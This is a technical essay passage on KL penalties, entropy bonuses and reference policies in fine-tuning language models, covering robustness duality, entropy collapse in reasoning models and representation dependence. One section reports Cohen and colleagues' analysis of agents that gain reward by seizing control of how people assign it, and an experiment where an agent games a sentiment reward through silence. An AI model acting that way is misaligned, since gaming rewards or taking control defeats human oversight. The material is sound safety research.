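Against the Gibbs policy, the worst change is Δr = r − log Z, which leaves every answer worth log Z = 1.027. The adversary raises A because this frees budget to lower C, which the policy gives far more often. Since all three answers are then worth the same, shifting probabilities between them would not raise the model's expected reward. Ortega and Lee identify this indifference as a feature of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. Husain and colleagues prove that a penalized policy is also optimal for its worst-case reward. For a single reply this result is weak, because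 every policy is optimal when all answers are worth the same.

Randomizing protects against an adversary only if the adversary chooses before the model draws its answer. An adversary who saw the answer first would lower that answer's reward, and randomizing would achieve nothing.

The adversary is imaginary, but it is reasonable to suspect the rewards it lowers. Under the formula Δr = β log(π/π0), it lowers the rewards of exactly those answers that training made more common. Training makes an answer more common when its reward is high, and sometimes the reward is high by mistake.

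### How much error the penalty covers

For an output with reference probability p, the budget requires p exp(Δr/β) ≤ 1, so the adversary can lower that output's reward by at most β log(1/p). With β = 0.1, this limit is about 1.38 when p = 10⁻⁶ and about 0.07 when p = 0.5.

Even these limits are generous, because the adversary must raise other rewards to come near them. A reward model that overrates one answer and gets the rest right is outside the budget altogether. The duality formula still gives a guarantee in that case, though a weaker one: the true expected reward can fall below J by at most β log Σ π0 exp(Δr/β). Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates a single output with reference probability 10⁻⁶:

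| Overrated by | Largest possible shortfall below J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 1.38 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.62 |

Up to about 1.38, the floor hardly moves. Beyond that, each further unit of error lowers it by nearly a full unit.

A larger β protects against larger errors in the reward, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the policy earns less if the reward was right. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) reached the odd conclusion that a higher temperature protects against fewer reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to the missing reference policy. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy but does affect the worst-case guarantee.

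Some experiments support the broader idea that varied behaviour still works when conditions change unexpectedly. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained policies to push an object to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus almost always hit the obstacle because it always took the same route. The policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got past. This experiment tests a change in the surroundings, not an error in the reward. Their theorem for such changes also requires training on a deliberately pessimistic reward. They report that only fairly large entropy weights bring robustness, and they don't present the method as the best one available.

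### Other penalties have other adversaries

Husain and colleagues show that every convex penalty corresponds to some adversary, and Ortega and Lee go through several examples, including the risk penalty investors use to choose a portfolio. In worst-case reasoning, choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which errors to guard against, so this reasoning gives no reason to choose KL(π‖π0) in particular.

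The penalties differ enormously in this respect. If a policy always gives one output, only that output's reward matters, so the most the adversary can take from it is the penalty for always giving it. For an output with reference probability 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the limits are:

| Penalty | Largest cut to the output's reward |
|---|---|
| β × total variation | 0.10 |
| β KL(π‖π0) | 1.38 |
| (β/2)(Σ π²/π0 − 1) | About 50,000 |
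| β KL(π0‖π) | No limit |

A developer who most feared large errors on rare outputs would choose one of the last two. The KL penalty suits a developer who thinks large overestimates are exponentially rare among the reference model's outputs. If the errors on those outputs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the largest shortfall below J is s²/(2β), which is only 0.05 when s = 0.1 and β = 0.1. For errors with heavier tails, the bound can be infinite.

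Showing that a policy solves some worst-case problem is also too easy to count as a justification. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of possible rewards, there is a reward whose MaxEnt policy is optimal in the worst case over the whole collection. Ortega and Lee remark that any policy is optimal for a suitably constructed objective. In the Gibbs formula, setting r = β log(π/π0) produces any policy π that gives only outputs the reference policy can give. The worst-case argument justifies a policy only if the developer has reason to expect the errors that the budget describes. Otherwise, the case for KL still rests on Luce's axiom and the convenience of comparing two replies at a time.

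### Looking for a hidden goal

Eysenbach and Levine give another problem in which randomizing is the best policy, but without an adversary. Someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars. The agent has beliefs about which jar holds the cookie, and it looks in one jar per attempt until it finds it. It does not remember where it has looked, and its probability of choosing each jar stays the same across attempts.

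If the cookie is in jar i, the expected number of attempts is 1/π(i). With beliefs p(i), the agent wants to minimize

Σ p(i)/π(i)

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Lagrange's method makes p(i)/π(i)² the same for every jar, so the best policy is proportional to the square root of the belief. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, it looks in the jars with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3:

| Policy | Expected attempts | Success on the first attempt |
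|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier jar | Infinite | 80% |
| Probabilities equal to the beliefs | 2 | 68% |
| Square root of the beliefs | 1.8 | 60% |

The second row is probability matching, which psychologists have observed in people and many other animals. It takes 2 attempts on average whatever the beliefs are, as long as neither is zero, so it does no better here than tossing a fair coin.

The square-root policy is a Gibbs policy with a uniform reference, where β = 1 if the reward is half the logarithm of the belief and β = 2 if it is the full logarithm. This is a rare case in which the problem determines the temperature. But this reward depends on the agent's belief, while the agent's gain from succeeding is the same for either jar. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their general proof gives no method for a designer to find a suitable reward. In their experiment with five options,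 they supplied a noisy version of the half-logarithm themselves, and the method converged to the best policy.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the agent doesn't remember its earlier attempts. An agent that remembers its first attempt can try the likelier jar and then the other, which takes 1.2 attempts on average without randomizing. Eysenbach and Levine call the assumption strong and defend it for cases where a failure reveals nothing about the true task. It doesn't fit one of their own examples, a doctor who tries treatments until one works, because doctors keep records of what they have tried.

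For a language model, the assumption holds when a user keeps regenerating a reply from the same prompt and the rejected replies are not in the model's context. A model that always gives the most likely answer can then fail the user on every try. If the user will read only one reply, the most likely answer is best, and if the rejected replies are in the context, the model can work through the alternatives in order. The argument therefore supports varied answers only for some uses of a model, and the amount of variety should match the user's opportunities to try again.

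### The cost of deciding

Another defence is that departing from the reference takes effort. An antelope that compared every escape route would be eaten before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, propose that a decision-maker starts with default probabilities and must expend effort to change them.

The effort of changing a policy can be derived from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of options. The effort of reaching a subset depends only on that subset's probability p, it is higher for less probable subsets, and the efforts of successive steps add up. Since probabilities multiply along the steps while efforts add, the effort must be proportional to log(1/p). In the physical model, compressing a gas of one molecule to a fraction p of its volume at constant temperature takes work proportional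 to log(1/p). For a change from π0 to π, the average effort is β KL(π‖π0), and the Gibbs policy maximizes expected reward minus this effort.

This cost probably doesn't apply to a language model. A tuned network does the same amount of computation for each token whether its policy is 0.1 nats from the reference or 10. The developer pays for training only once, and the price depends on the number of training steps and the size of the model. In the three-answer example, the policy that always answers C would be no more expensive to run than the Gibbs policy.

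Some systems do search when they answer, by drawing several replies from the reference model and keeping one. Even then, the divergence is a poor measure of the work, because the number of draws grows exponentially with it. Drawing until C appears takes five draws on average, and the divergence is log 5. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, it would take a million draws on average, but the divergence would be only 13.8 nats. Ortega and Braun's additive cost fits a search that can discard options in stages, as when someone finds a number by repeatedly halving the range.

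Ortega and Braun also relate 1/β to the number of samples a decision-maker draws before keeping the best. They prove that the Gibbs policy and the distribution of the best sample become exponentially close as 1/β and the number of samples grow. This is weak evidence of a connection, because both distributions then put nearly all their probability on the best option. They differ when the numbers are small. For example, the better of two reference answers is A, B or C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, while the Gibbs policy that chooses C just as often chooses A and B with probability 0.32 each.

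Their theory also requires that the decision-maker not reason about the resources it uses, since finding the best trade-off would be harder than the original problem. It simply searches until its resources run out, and its choices look to an observer like a Gibbs policy. Ortega and Braun leave the relation to computing time and memory for later work. On this account, choices are random because the search stops early, so a decision-maker with more resources should randomize less. The theory gives a developer no reason to prefer a Gibbs policy if the developer can train a model to give the best answer without using more resources per reply.

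## The choice of reference policy

The arguments so far take the reference policy as given and concern how far to move from it. MaxEnt also assumes a starting point. For a die, it treats the six faces alike before any information comes in, which seems harmless because the faces form a ready-made list. Continuous quantities have no such list, so the maximum entropy distribution depends on a reference measure that the principle does not determine.

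### Jaynes's measure

The obvious way to extend entropy to continuous quantities is to replace the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The distribution that maximizes this integral depends on the coordinates. This is why the delivery robot, whose speeds ranged from 1 to 2 metres per second, behaved differently once the engineer switched to seconds per metre.

Jaynes remarked in 1968 that nobody had derived this integral. A derivation would start from a list of separate points and let them crowd together. The limit then depends on how densely they crowd in each region. Jaynes called this density m(x) and obtained

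H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

A change of coordinates multiplies p and m by the same factor, so H stays the same. Maximizing H is again the minimum relative entropy rule, with m in place of π0.

With no constraint, the solution is m. Jaynes therefore read m as the distribution of someone in "complete ignorance", and admitted that the conclusions depend on it. To choose m, Jaynes proposed listing the problem's symmetries, which are the changes that would leave it looking exactly the same, and requiring that m be unaffected by them. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a positive quantity should keep the same distribution after a change of units, so m must be proportional to 1/x. With that measure, the robot exceeds 1.5 metres per second 41.5% of the time, whether the engineer works with speeds or with seconds per metre. The ignorance here isn't quite complete, because the fixed limits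 of 1 and 2 supply a scale. Jaynes conceded that m stays partly undetermined when a problem has too few symmetries.

Text has very few symmetries that would justify a uniform distribution. Swapping two faces of an unknown die leaves the problem unchanged, but swapping "the" with a fragment of computer code throughout the vocabulary changes it for anyone who knows something about language. Jaynes's method therefore gives a literate developer no reason to start from a uniform distribution over tokens. Caticha similarly reserves the uniform distribution for extreme ignorance.

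### Four candidates

A developer has roughly these options:

| Reference policy | What its probabilities record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over tokens | Only the size of the vocabulary | Nearly every output is gibberish |
| Pretrained model | How often text follows a given context | Common text can be bad text |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | How the writers of example answers respond | The examples cover few situations |
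| Trusted demonstrator | What a trusted person would do | Developers only have samples of the behaviour |

A short calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Let S be the set of outputs with the highest reward, r_max. The filtered model π0(·|S) has a divergence of log(1/π0(S)) from the reference, so its penalized objective is r_max − β log(1/π0(S)). The Gibbs policy scores at least as well on that objective, and its expected reward is never below its objective. Hence

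r_max − E[r] ≤ β log(1/π0(S))

Suppose the answer to a maths problem takes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, and the set S of acceptable ways to write it has 10¹⁰⁰ members. Then log(1/π0(S)) is about 11,700 nats under the uniform reference and 4.6 nats under a pretrained model that solves the problem once in a hundred attempts. With a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing and β = 0.001, the Gibbs policy built on the pretrained model passes practically every time. The one built on the uniform reference practically never passes, because the reward multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1,000), which is far too small to make up for a starting probability of about exp(−11,700).

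For training with an entropy bonus, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives a bound that contains this same term. The bias therefore grows with vocabulary size, reply length and the scarcity of good answers. In the paper's artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was.

### Entropy bonuses in reasoning models

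Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, show how the pull toward uniformity affects a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They removed the KL penalty, so the entropy bonus was the only term pulling the model toward a reference policy, in this case the uniform one.

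With a weight of 0.001 on the entropy bonus, entropy still fell early in training and the bonus made little difference. With a weight of 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. Jiang and colleagues compared the model trained with the larger weight to the original model on a competition question. Before training, a few sensible tokens held nearly all the probability for the first word of the answer. Afterwards, the distribution was almost flat across the vocabulary, many of the top tokens were meaningless, and the answer consisted mostly of such tokens. The trained model was uncertain at nearly every position, while the original had been uncertain at only a few, often at words like "To" or "Then" that set the direction of the argument.

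Their remedy, SIREN, limits the bonus in three ways. It counts entropy only among the likeliest tokens at each position, and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. It also replaces "as much entropy as possible" with a target, the entropy that the model had at the start, and penalizes the squared distance from it. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Most frequent answer correct (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
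|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 21.3 |
| Reward only | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the limit on tokens | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the limit on positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without the entropy target | 44.3 | 30.6 |

Part of SIREN's lead comes from small tests. On each of two thirty-question competition sets, it beat the best rival by two questions. The drop in the last row is much larger. Without the target, entropy climbed too high even at a weight of 0.0001, although the bonus applied only to plausible tokens. The original model's uneven preferences among those tokens were evidently worth keeping too.

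The damage also depends on length. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the bonus moving a small probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, so that a reply of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 0.001, that probability is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a bad token, which is too pessimistic for models that notice and correct their mistakes, but the experiments fit the pattern. On the MATH problem set, small bonuses helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model when replies were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight tested hurt it when the limit was 4,096. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, the same weight lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to almost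 zero.

Huang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to tokens the model already gives a relatively high probability, in one version just the top two, and report consistent gains without an entropy target like SIREN's. Shen drops the least likely tokens, arguing that they are unlikely to be optimal after pretraining. All three remedies thus reintroduce a learned reference in crude form, as a list of permitted tokens. It is still unsettled whether language models need an entropy bonus at all. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without one.

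Keeping a KL penalty alongside the bonus does not remove the problem. With weights β on the penalty and γ on the entropy, the two terms combine into a single KL penalty of weight β + γ, whose reference is proportional to

π0(y)^(β/(β+γ))

With equal weights, the new reference is the square root of the old one, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose that at some position one sensible token has probability 0.999 and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. Each nonsense token has probability 10⁻⁸, the square root of which is 10⁻⁴. After rescaling, the nonsense tokens together have 91% of the probability under the new reference.

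### What a pretrained model's probabilities measure

Pretraining raises the probability of text that people wrote, which amounts to minimizing KL(data‖model). A pretrained model's probability of 0.001 for a continuation is an estimate that the continuation follows about one in a thousand such contexts.

The pretrained model's probabilities are estimated from an enormous amount of text, so they represent neither ignorance in Jaynes's sense nor approval. If most web pages on a topic repeat a myth, an accurate model gives the myth most of the probability, and a careful correction may be rare. Jaynes's method allows an unequal starting distribution when it carries information about the question at hand. Here, the developer wants to know which reply the model should give, but the frequencies show which reply a typical writer would give.

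There is still a good case for using them. The reference keeps the text fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, as the model that solved one problem in a hundred shows. Developers also usually fit reward models to judgments of replies that a language model wrote, so the scores are more trustworthy for that kind of text than for strings unlike anything a judge has seen.

All of these are reasons to avoid outputs to which the pretrained model assigns extremely low probability. They are much weaker reasons for a reply that is twice as common as another to start with twice the probability, although the Gibbs formula carries such ratios into the tuned policy.

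Supervised fine-tuning moves the reference policy closer to behavior the developer approves of, because the developer chooses who writes the examples. A model trained on a few thousand good answers to medical questions imitates doctors instead of everyone who posts about medicine. But it still learns that imitation from samples, and the KL penalty measures distance from the model rather than from the doctors it imitates.

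### An imitator and the person it imitates

If developers could penalize KL(π‖τ) directly, where τ is a trusted person's policy, they would have a firm guarantee, because the penalty would be infinite if π gave any probability to something τ never does. But *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) states that nobody can calculate KL(π‖τ) without access to the expert's policy, whereas demonstrations do allow an estimate of KL(τ‖π). Developers therefore train an imitator π0 on demonstrations, which makes KL(τ‖π0) small, and then keep KL(π‖π0) small during reward training.

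*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that small values of KL(π‖π0) and KL(τ‖π0) do not bound KL(π‖τ), where π is the tuned policy, π0 the imitator and τ the trusted person. In its two-action example, the person never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time, so KL(τ‖π0) is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. A tuned policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. If KL(π‖π0) may be as large as 1 nat, the tuned policy could press the button 36% of the time.

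Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would not fix this. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that covers every computable model of how the demonstrator and the environment behave. A model whose shortest program is n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes people acting.

Any model that fits the observations has a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens and pursues a utility function U from then on. If E has never happened, both versions fit the observations equally well, so the variant keeps its initial share of the weight, which depends only on the length of the extra code. An extra 20 bits would leave the variants with about a millionth of the weight, so a policy that switches to pursuing U would diverge from the imitator by at most log(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats.

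The theorem makes this precise. K(·) denotes the length of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. If E is unprecedented and occurs now, then for any value v below the best achievable, some policy achieves more than v, and its divergence from the imitator is at most

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h))]/log 2

Here d is a constant, roughly the length of the code for a search procedure and Bayes' theorem. The bound covers the whole future, however long, and does not depend directly on how much the imitator has seen. More observations help only by raising K(E), because once simple events have happened, only more complex ones remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

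The result is alarming only if near-maximal utility is bad. Cohen and colleagues assume this, giving the example of an agent that can secure maximal reward permanently only by seizing control of how people assign it. The agent must also be clever enough to find such a strategy. Even short code may be long relative to a KL budget. A thousand bits of extra code would permit a divergence of 693 nats, far above the roughly 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short text. The theorem is mostly relevant to agents that run for a long time, for which small divergences at each step add up to a large total.

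### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a real model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received more reward for more positive replies. They also used Mixtral as the reference policy, and designed the agent to keep its total divergence from it within a fixed limit over a 256-token conversation.

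With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same strategy but stayed silent only part of the time. Most of the budget went to the first few turns, because a model predicts more silence after several silent turns. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untuned model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

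A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain any behaviour that the reference produces once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but they had no way to measure it. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of their argument untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because they maximize reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show clearly that a policy can use some of its budget to enter an odd pattern and then continue it using almost no more. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent.

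None of this is a reason to prefer a different penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the flawed utility become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted person. In the three-answer example, the total-variation solution likewise moved probability from A to C and left B unchanged.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still credible given the observations, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three credible models assign probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 to the person pressing the button. The lowest probabilities are then 0 for pressing and 0.98 for not pressing. With the remaining probability of 0.02, the imitator asks a person what to do.

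If the true model of the demonstrator is in the credible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Its lower probabilities can only increase the penalty, so every policy within a given budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. Ordinary imitation lacks this guarantee. A designer can make the chance of excluding the true model as small as desired by making the set large enough.

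Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. An ensemble of networks might approximate the credible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be catastrophic. If the credible models disagree completely, the imitator assigns every action probability zero and can only ask for help. Requests for help become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

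Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on LessWrong raised a more basic objection, that a system tied to what people might do may be unable to exceed human abilities. One commenter argued that judgments of outcomes extend further than judgments of behaviour, since a person could confidently reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. Another doubted this difference, because anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection and claim only that their scheme could allow "decently-superhuman performance".

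Two theoretical papers study when imitation can bring a policy close to its demonstrator in the direction of KL divergence that reward training needs. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds KL(imitator‖expert) for an imitator that mixes the observed frequencies with a fixed distribution. The bound includes the fixed distribution's divergence from the expert, which is infinite if that distribution includes an action the expert never takes. For learning from feedback on actions, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) assumes a limit on the ratio of any course of action's probability under the learner to its probability under the demonstrator. Even a per-step limit of exp(0.01) allows a ratio of 22,026 over a thousand steps. These assumptions are reasonable for learning a skill, but they exclude the button example, and a safety guarantee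 has to cover actions that a trusted person would never take.

### References that are too certain

An imitator can also err in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) reports this error in simulated robots. The reference policy was a neural network fitted to an expert's movements, and for each situation it gave a normal distribution over actions with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. In unfamiliar situations σ0 should have grown, but it shrank toward zero, so the policy was most confident where it had no data.

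The KL penalty between two normal distributions includes the term

(μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²)

If the new policy's mean differs from the reference's by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats when σ0 = 0.1 and 50 nats when σ0 = 0.01. The penalty therefore forced the robot to copy poor guesses, and the large gradients made training unstable. Setting a minimum for σ0 did not solve the problem. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from its data. In a door-opening task, they gave every reference the same means and varied only the uncertainty. Policies trained with the networks' uncertainty succeeded at most 20% of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's uncertainty succeeded nearly every time.

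Rudner et al. and Cohen et al. both want a reference policy that represents its own uncertainty, but they draw opposite conclusions about how to use it. Rudner et al. would loosen the penalty where the reference is uncertain, so that the robot can explore and let the reward guide it, whereas Cohen et al. would tighten it until a person gives advice. Loosening the penalty is better for opening a door in simulation, where the reward is hard to get wrong and mistakes do no harm. The case for asking a person grows stronger the more the reward itself is in doubt in unfamiliar situations.

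## How the answer depends on the description of outcomes

A reference policy gives probabilities to a list of alternatives, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. A developer could list a model's possible replies as token strings, meanings, or effects on the user. MaxEnt starts by treating the listed items alike, so splitting one item into several can change the resulting probabilities even though the situation is the same. Critics call this representation dependence.

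### Colours and birds

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, begin with an object we know nothing about. If the only word for describing it is "colourful", MaxEnt assigns a probability of 1/2 to the object being colourful. Suppose the vocabulary instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them applies. The object is then colourful in seven of the eight combinations of true and false, so MaxEnt assigns a probability of 7/8.

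Their other example starts from the information that half of all birds fly. The words "bird" and "fly" allow four combinations. Making them equally probable agrees with the information, so a random object is a bird with probability 1/2. The words "bird" and "flying bird" allow only three, since a flying bird must be a bird. Making those equally probable also agrees with the information, but the probability that the object is a bird becomes 2/3.

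Jaeger (1998), in *Measure Selection*, gives a similar case. If we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, MaxEnt sets it to 0.5, or to 0.75 if we describe life as "plant life or animal life". Jaeger separates this problem from language dependence, in which adding an unrelated word to the vocabulary changes the answer. MaxEnt doesn't have that fault, although a rival rule that averages all the permitted distributions does. *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) lists the belief that MaxEnt is language dependent among three widespread misunderstandings. The belief is mistaken in Jaeger's narrow sense, but the Mars example shows that MaxEnt's answer can still depend on how we describe the outcomes.

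### The price of full independence

Halpern and Koller asked whether a better rule could avoid the problem. They define a translation as a mapping from statements in one vocabulary to statements in another that preserves their logical relations and adds no information. A rule is representation independent if it reaches equivalent conclusions before and after every such translation.

This requirement rules out any definite probability for "colourful" when we know nothing. Suppose a rule gives it probability α, and the richer vocabulary has four exclusive possibilities: red, blue, green and colourless. One translation turns "colourful" into "red", so red must also have probability α. Similar translations give α to blue and to green. But another translation turns "colourful" into "red, blue or green", so the three together must also have probability α. Then 3α = α, so α is 0. The same argument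 applied to "colourless" makes 1 − α equal to 0, so α would also have to be 1, which is a contradiction.

Halpern and Koller prove a general version. If we know only facts we are certain of, a representation-independent rule is essentially logical entailment. Where those facts leave a question open, the rule's strongest conclusion is that the probability lies between 0 and 1. They call a rule robust if its conclusions don't change when someone adds definitions that link the old vocabulary to a new one. Robustness is a stricter requirement, and it reduces a rule to essentially logical entailment for every kind of knowledge.

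In 1995 they had claimed nearly as much for representation independence itself, but Jaeger found some odd exceptions. One representation-independent rule, which has no obvious use, turns a probability of "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing to what logic allows.

They also prove that no representation-independent rule can treat unrelated facts as independent by default. Suppose we know only that a claim p has probability 0.75, and q is an unrelated claim. The default makes p and q independent. But we could describe the same situation using p and the claim that p and q are both true or both false. The default would then make those two claims independent. Both pairs can be independent only if q has probability 1/2. Every claim about which we know nothing must therefore have probability 1/2, which is impossible for three mutually exclusive claims, such as that a ball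 is red, that it is blue and that it is green.

A defender of MaxEnt therefore has to choose between default independence and full representation independence. Shore and Johnson's derivation uses default independence as an axiom, so it rules out full representation independence. A cautious reasoner could give up default independence and decline to name a probability, but a model can't, because it has to produce some reply and its policy needs definite probabilities.

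### Carrying over the prior

Relative entropy offers a partial way out. Halpern and Koller say that two priors correspond if every statement has the same probability as its translation. They prove that if the priors correspond, minimizing relative entropy under the same constraint gives results that also correspond. For the birds, we could start with a probability of 1/4 for each combination of "bird" and "fly". Carried over to the other vocabulary, this prior gives 1/4 to flying birds, 1/4 to other birds and 1/2 to everything else. The probability that a random object is a bird is then:

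| What we learn | MaxEnt with "bird" and "fly" | MaxEnt with "bird" and "flying bird" | Relative entropy, prior carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds fly | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% of birds fly | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

(The fall from 0.50 to 0.41 is the Judy Benjamin effect, which carrying over the prior does nothing to prevent.)

MaxEnt is the special case of minimizing relative entropy in which the prior is uniform, so it is guaranteed to give the same answer under two descriptions of the outcomes only when the uniform prior on one translates into the uniform prior on the other. This happens when the translation splits every outcome into the same number of parts. It doesn't happen when the translation splits "colourful" into three and leaves "colourless" whole.

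A designer can also decide which translations to respect. Halpern and Koller would let someone refine "colourful" into three colours, but see no reason to respect a translation that turns "red" into "sparrow". If the designer starts from the whole set of priors under which separate topics are independent, the rule still treats those topics as independent by default, and translations that stay within a topic don't affect it.

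### Nine phrasings against one

Suppose a model could say either of two equally good things. The first has nine possible phrasings and the second has one. An entropy bonus over strings makes all ten strings equally probable, so the model says the first thing 90% of the time. With an entropy bonus over meanings, it would say each thing 50% of the time.

More generally, if a meaning has n phrasings with the same reward r, an entropy bonus over strings gives it a probability proportional to n exp(r/β). Having n phrasings instead of one therefore has the same effect as adding β log n to the reward. At β = 1, nine phrasings add the equivalent of 2.20, so a policy choosing between a meaning with nine phrasings and a meaning with one would still produce the first 77% of the time if the second had a reward one point higher.

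Entropy over strings is the sum of two parts:

H(strings) = H(meanings) + Σ π(m) H(phrasings of m)

The policy that gives every string the same probability has 0.325 nats of variety in meaning and 1.978 in wording, or 2.303 in total. A policy that divided its probability equally between the meanings would have 0.693 nats in meaning and 1.099 in wording, or 1.792 in total. The bonus is therefore larger for the first policy, because its wording varies more, even though it has less than half of the available variety in meaning.

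The economist Gérard Debreu raised the same problem for Luce's choice axiom in 1960. In the usual version, a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds blue buses that are identical except for their colour. Luce's axiom keeps the odds of driving against the red bus at 1 to 1, and the traveller doesn't care about colour, so all three options get a probability of 1/3. Adding a second colour has raised the probability of taking a bus from 1/2 to 2/3. A sensible model would keep driving at 1/2 and give each colour of bus 1/4, but this changes the odds of driving against the red bus to 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

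The Gibbs policy gives the sensible answer if the reference policy changes from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when a second bus is added. Language models are an easier case, because the vocabulary already determines every possible string and training adds no new ones. The result then depends on whether the reference policy has divided a meaning's probability among its phrasings or has given each phrasing a full share.

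### When regrouping changes nothing

If the reward depends only on meaning, the KL penalty avoids the problem. Write π0(m) for the reference policy's total probability for meaning m, the sum of π0(y) over all the strings y that express it. If every such string has the same reward r(m), the Gibbs policy's total for m is

Σ π0(y) exp(r(m)/β)/Z = π0(m) exp(r(m)/β)/Z

The right-hand side is the Gibbs policy for a developer who lists meanings instead of strings. Z is the same for both, because it adds up the same terms in a different order. So reweighting the strings and then grouping them gives the same result as grouping them first and then reweighting. The number of phrasings a meaning has doesn't affect its total probability, provided that their reference probabilities add up to the meaning's reference probability.

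In the example, suppose the reference gives each meaning probability 1/2. The nine phrasings might split their half equally, with 1/18 each, or one of them might have nearly all of it. If the rewards are equal, the Gibbs policy gives each meaning probability 1/2 in both cases. The result also holds if the developer fixes a required reward instead of β, because the expected reward and the KL divergence are the same under both descriptions. This is Halpern and Koller's result about corresponding priors, applied to a reward constraint.

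With an entropy bonus, the answer changes with the description of outcomes, as in the delivery robot example, because each new description brings a new uniform reference. The KL penalty avoids this problem, but only because the reference policy already assigns a probability to each meaning.

### When the reward depends on wording

Reward models score strings, and two phrasings of the same answer rarely get exactly the same score. The Gibbs policy's total for a meaning is then proportional to

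π0(m) exp(s(m)/β), with s(m) = β log E[exp(r/β) | m]

where the expectation is over the reference policy's phrasings of m. The effective score s(m) is at least the average reward of those phrasings, and it exceeds the average whenever their rewards vary. If the variation is small compared with β, the excess is about the variance divided by 2β. As β shrinks, s(m) approaches the reward of the best phrasing.

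Suppose the reference gives probability 1/2 to each of two meanings, A and B. Every phrasing of A has reward 1. Phrasings of B have reward 0 or 2, each equally likely under the reference, so B's average reward is also 1.

| β | Effective score of the uneven meaning | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.790 |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.9999 |

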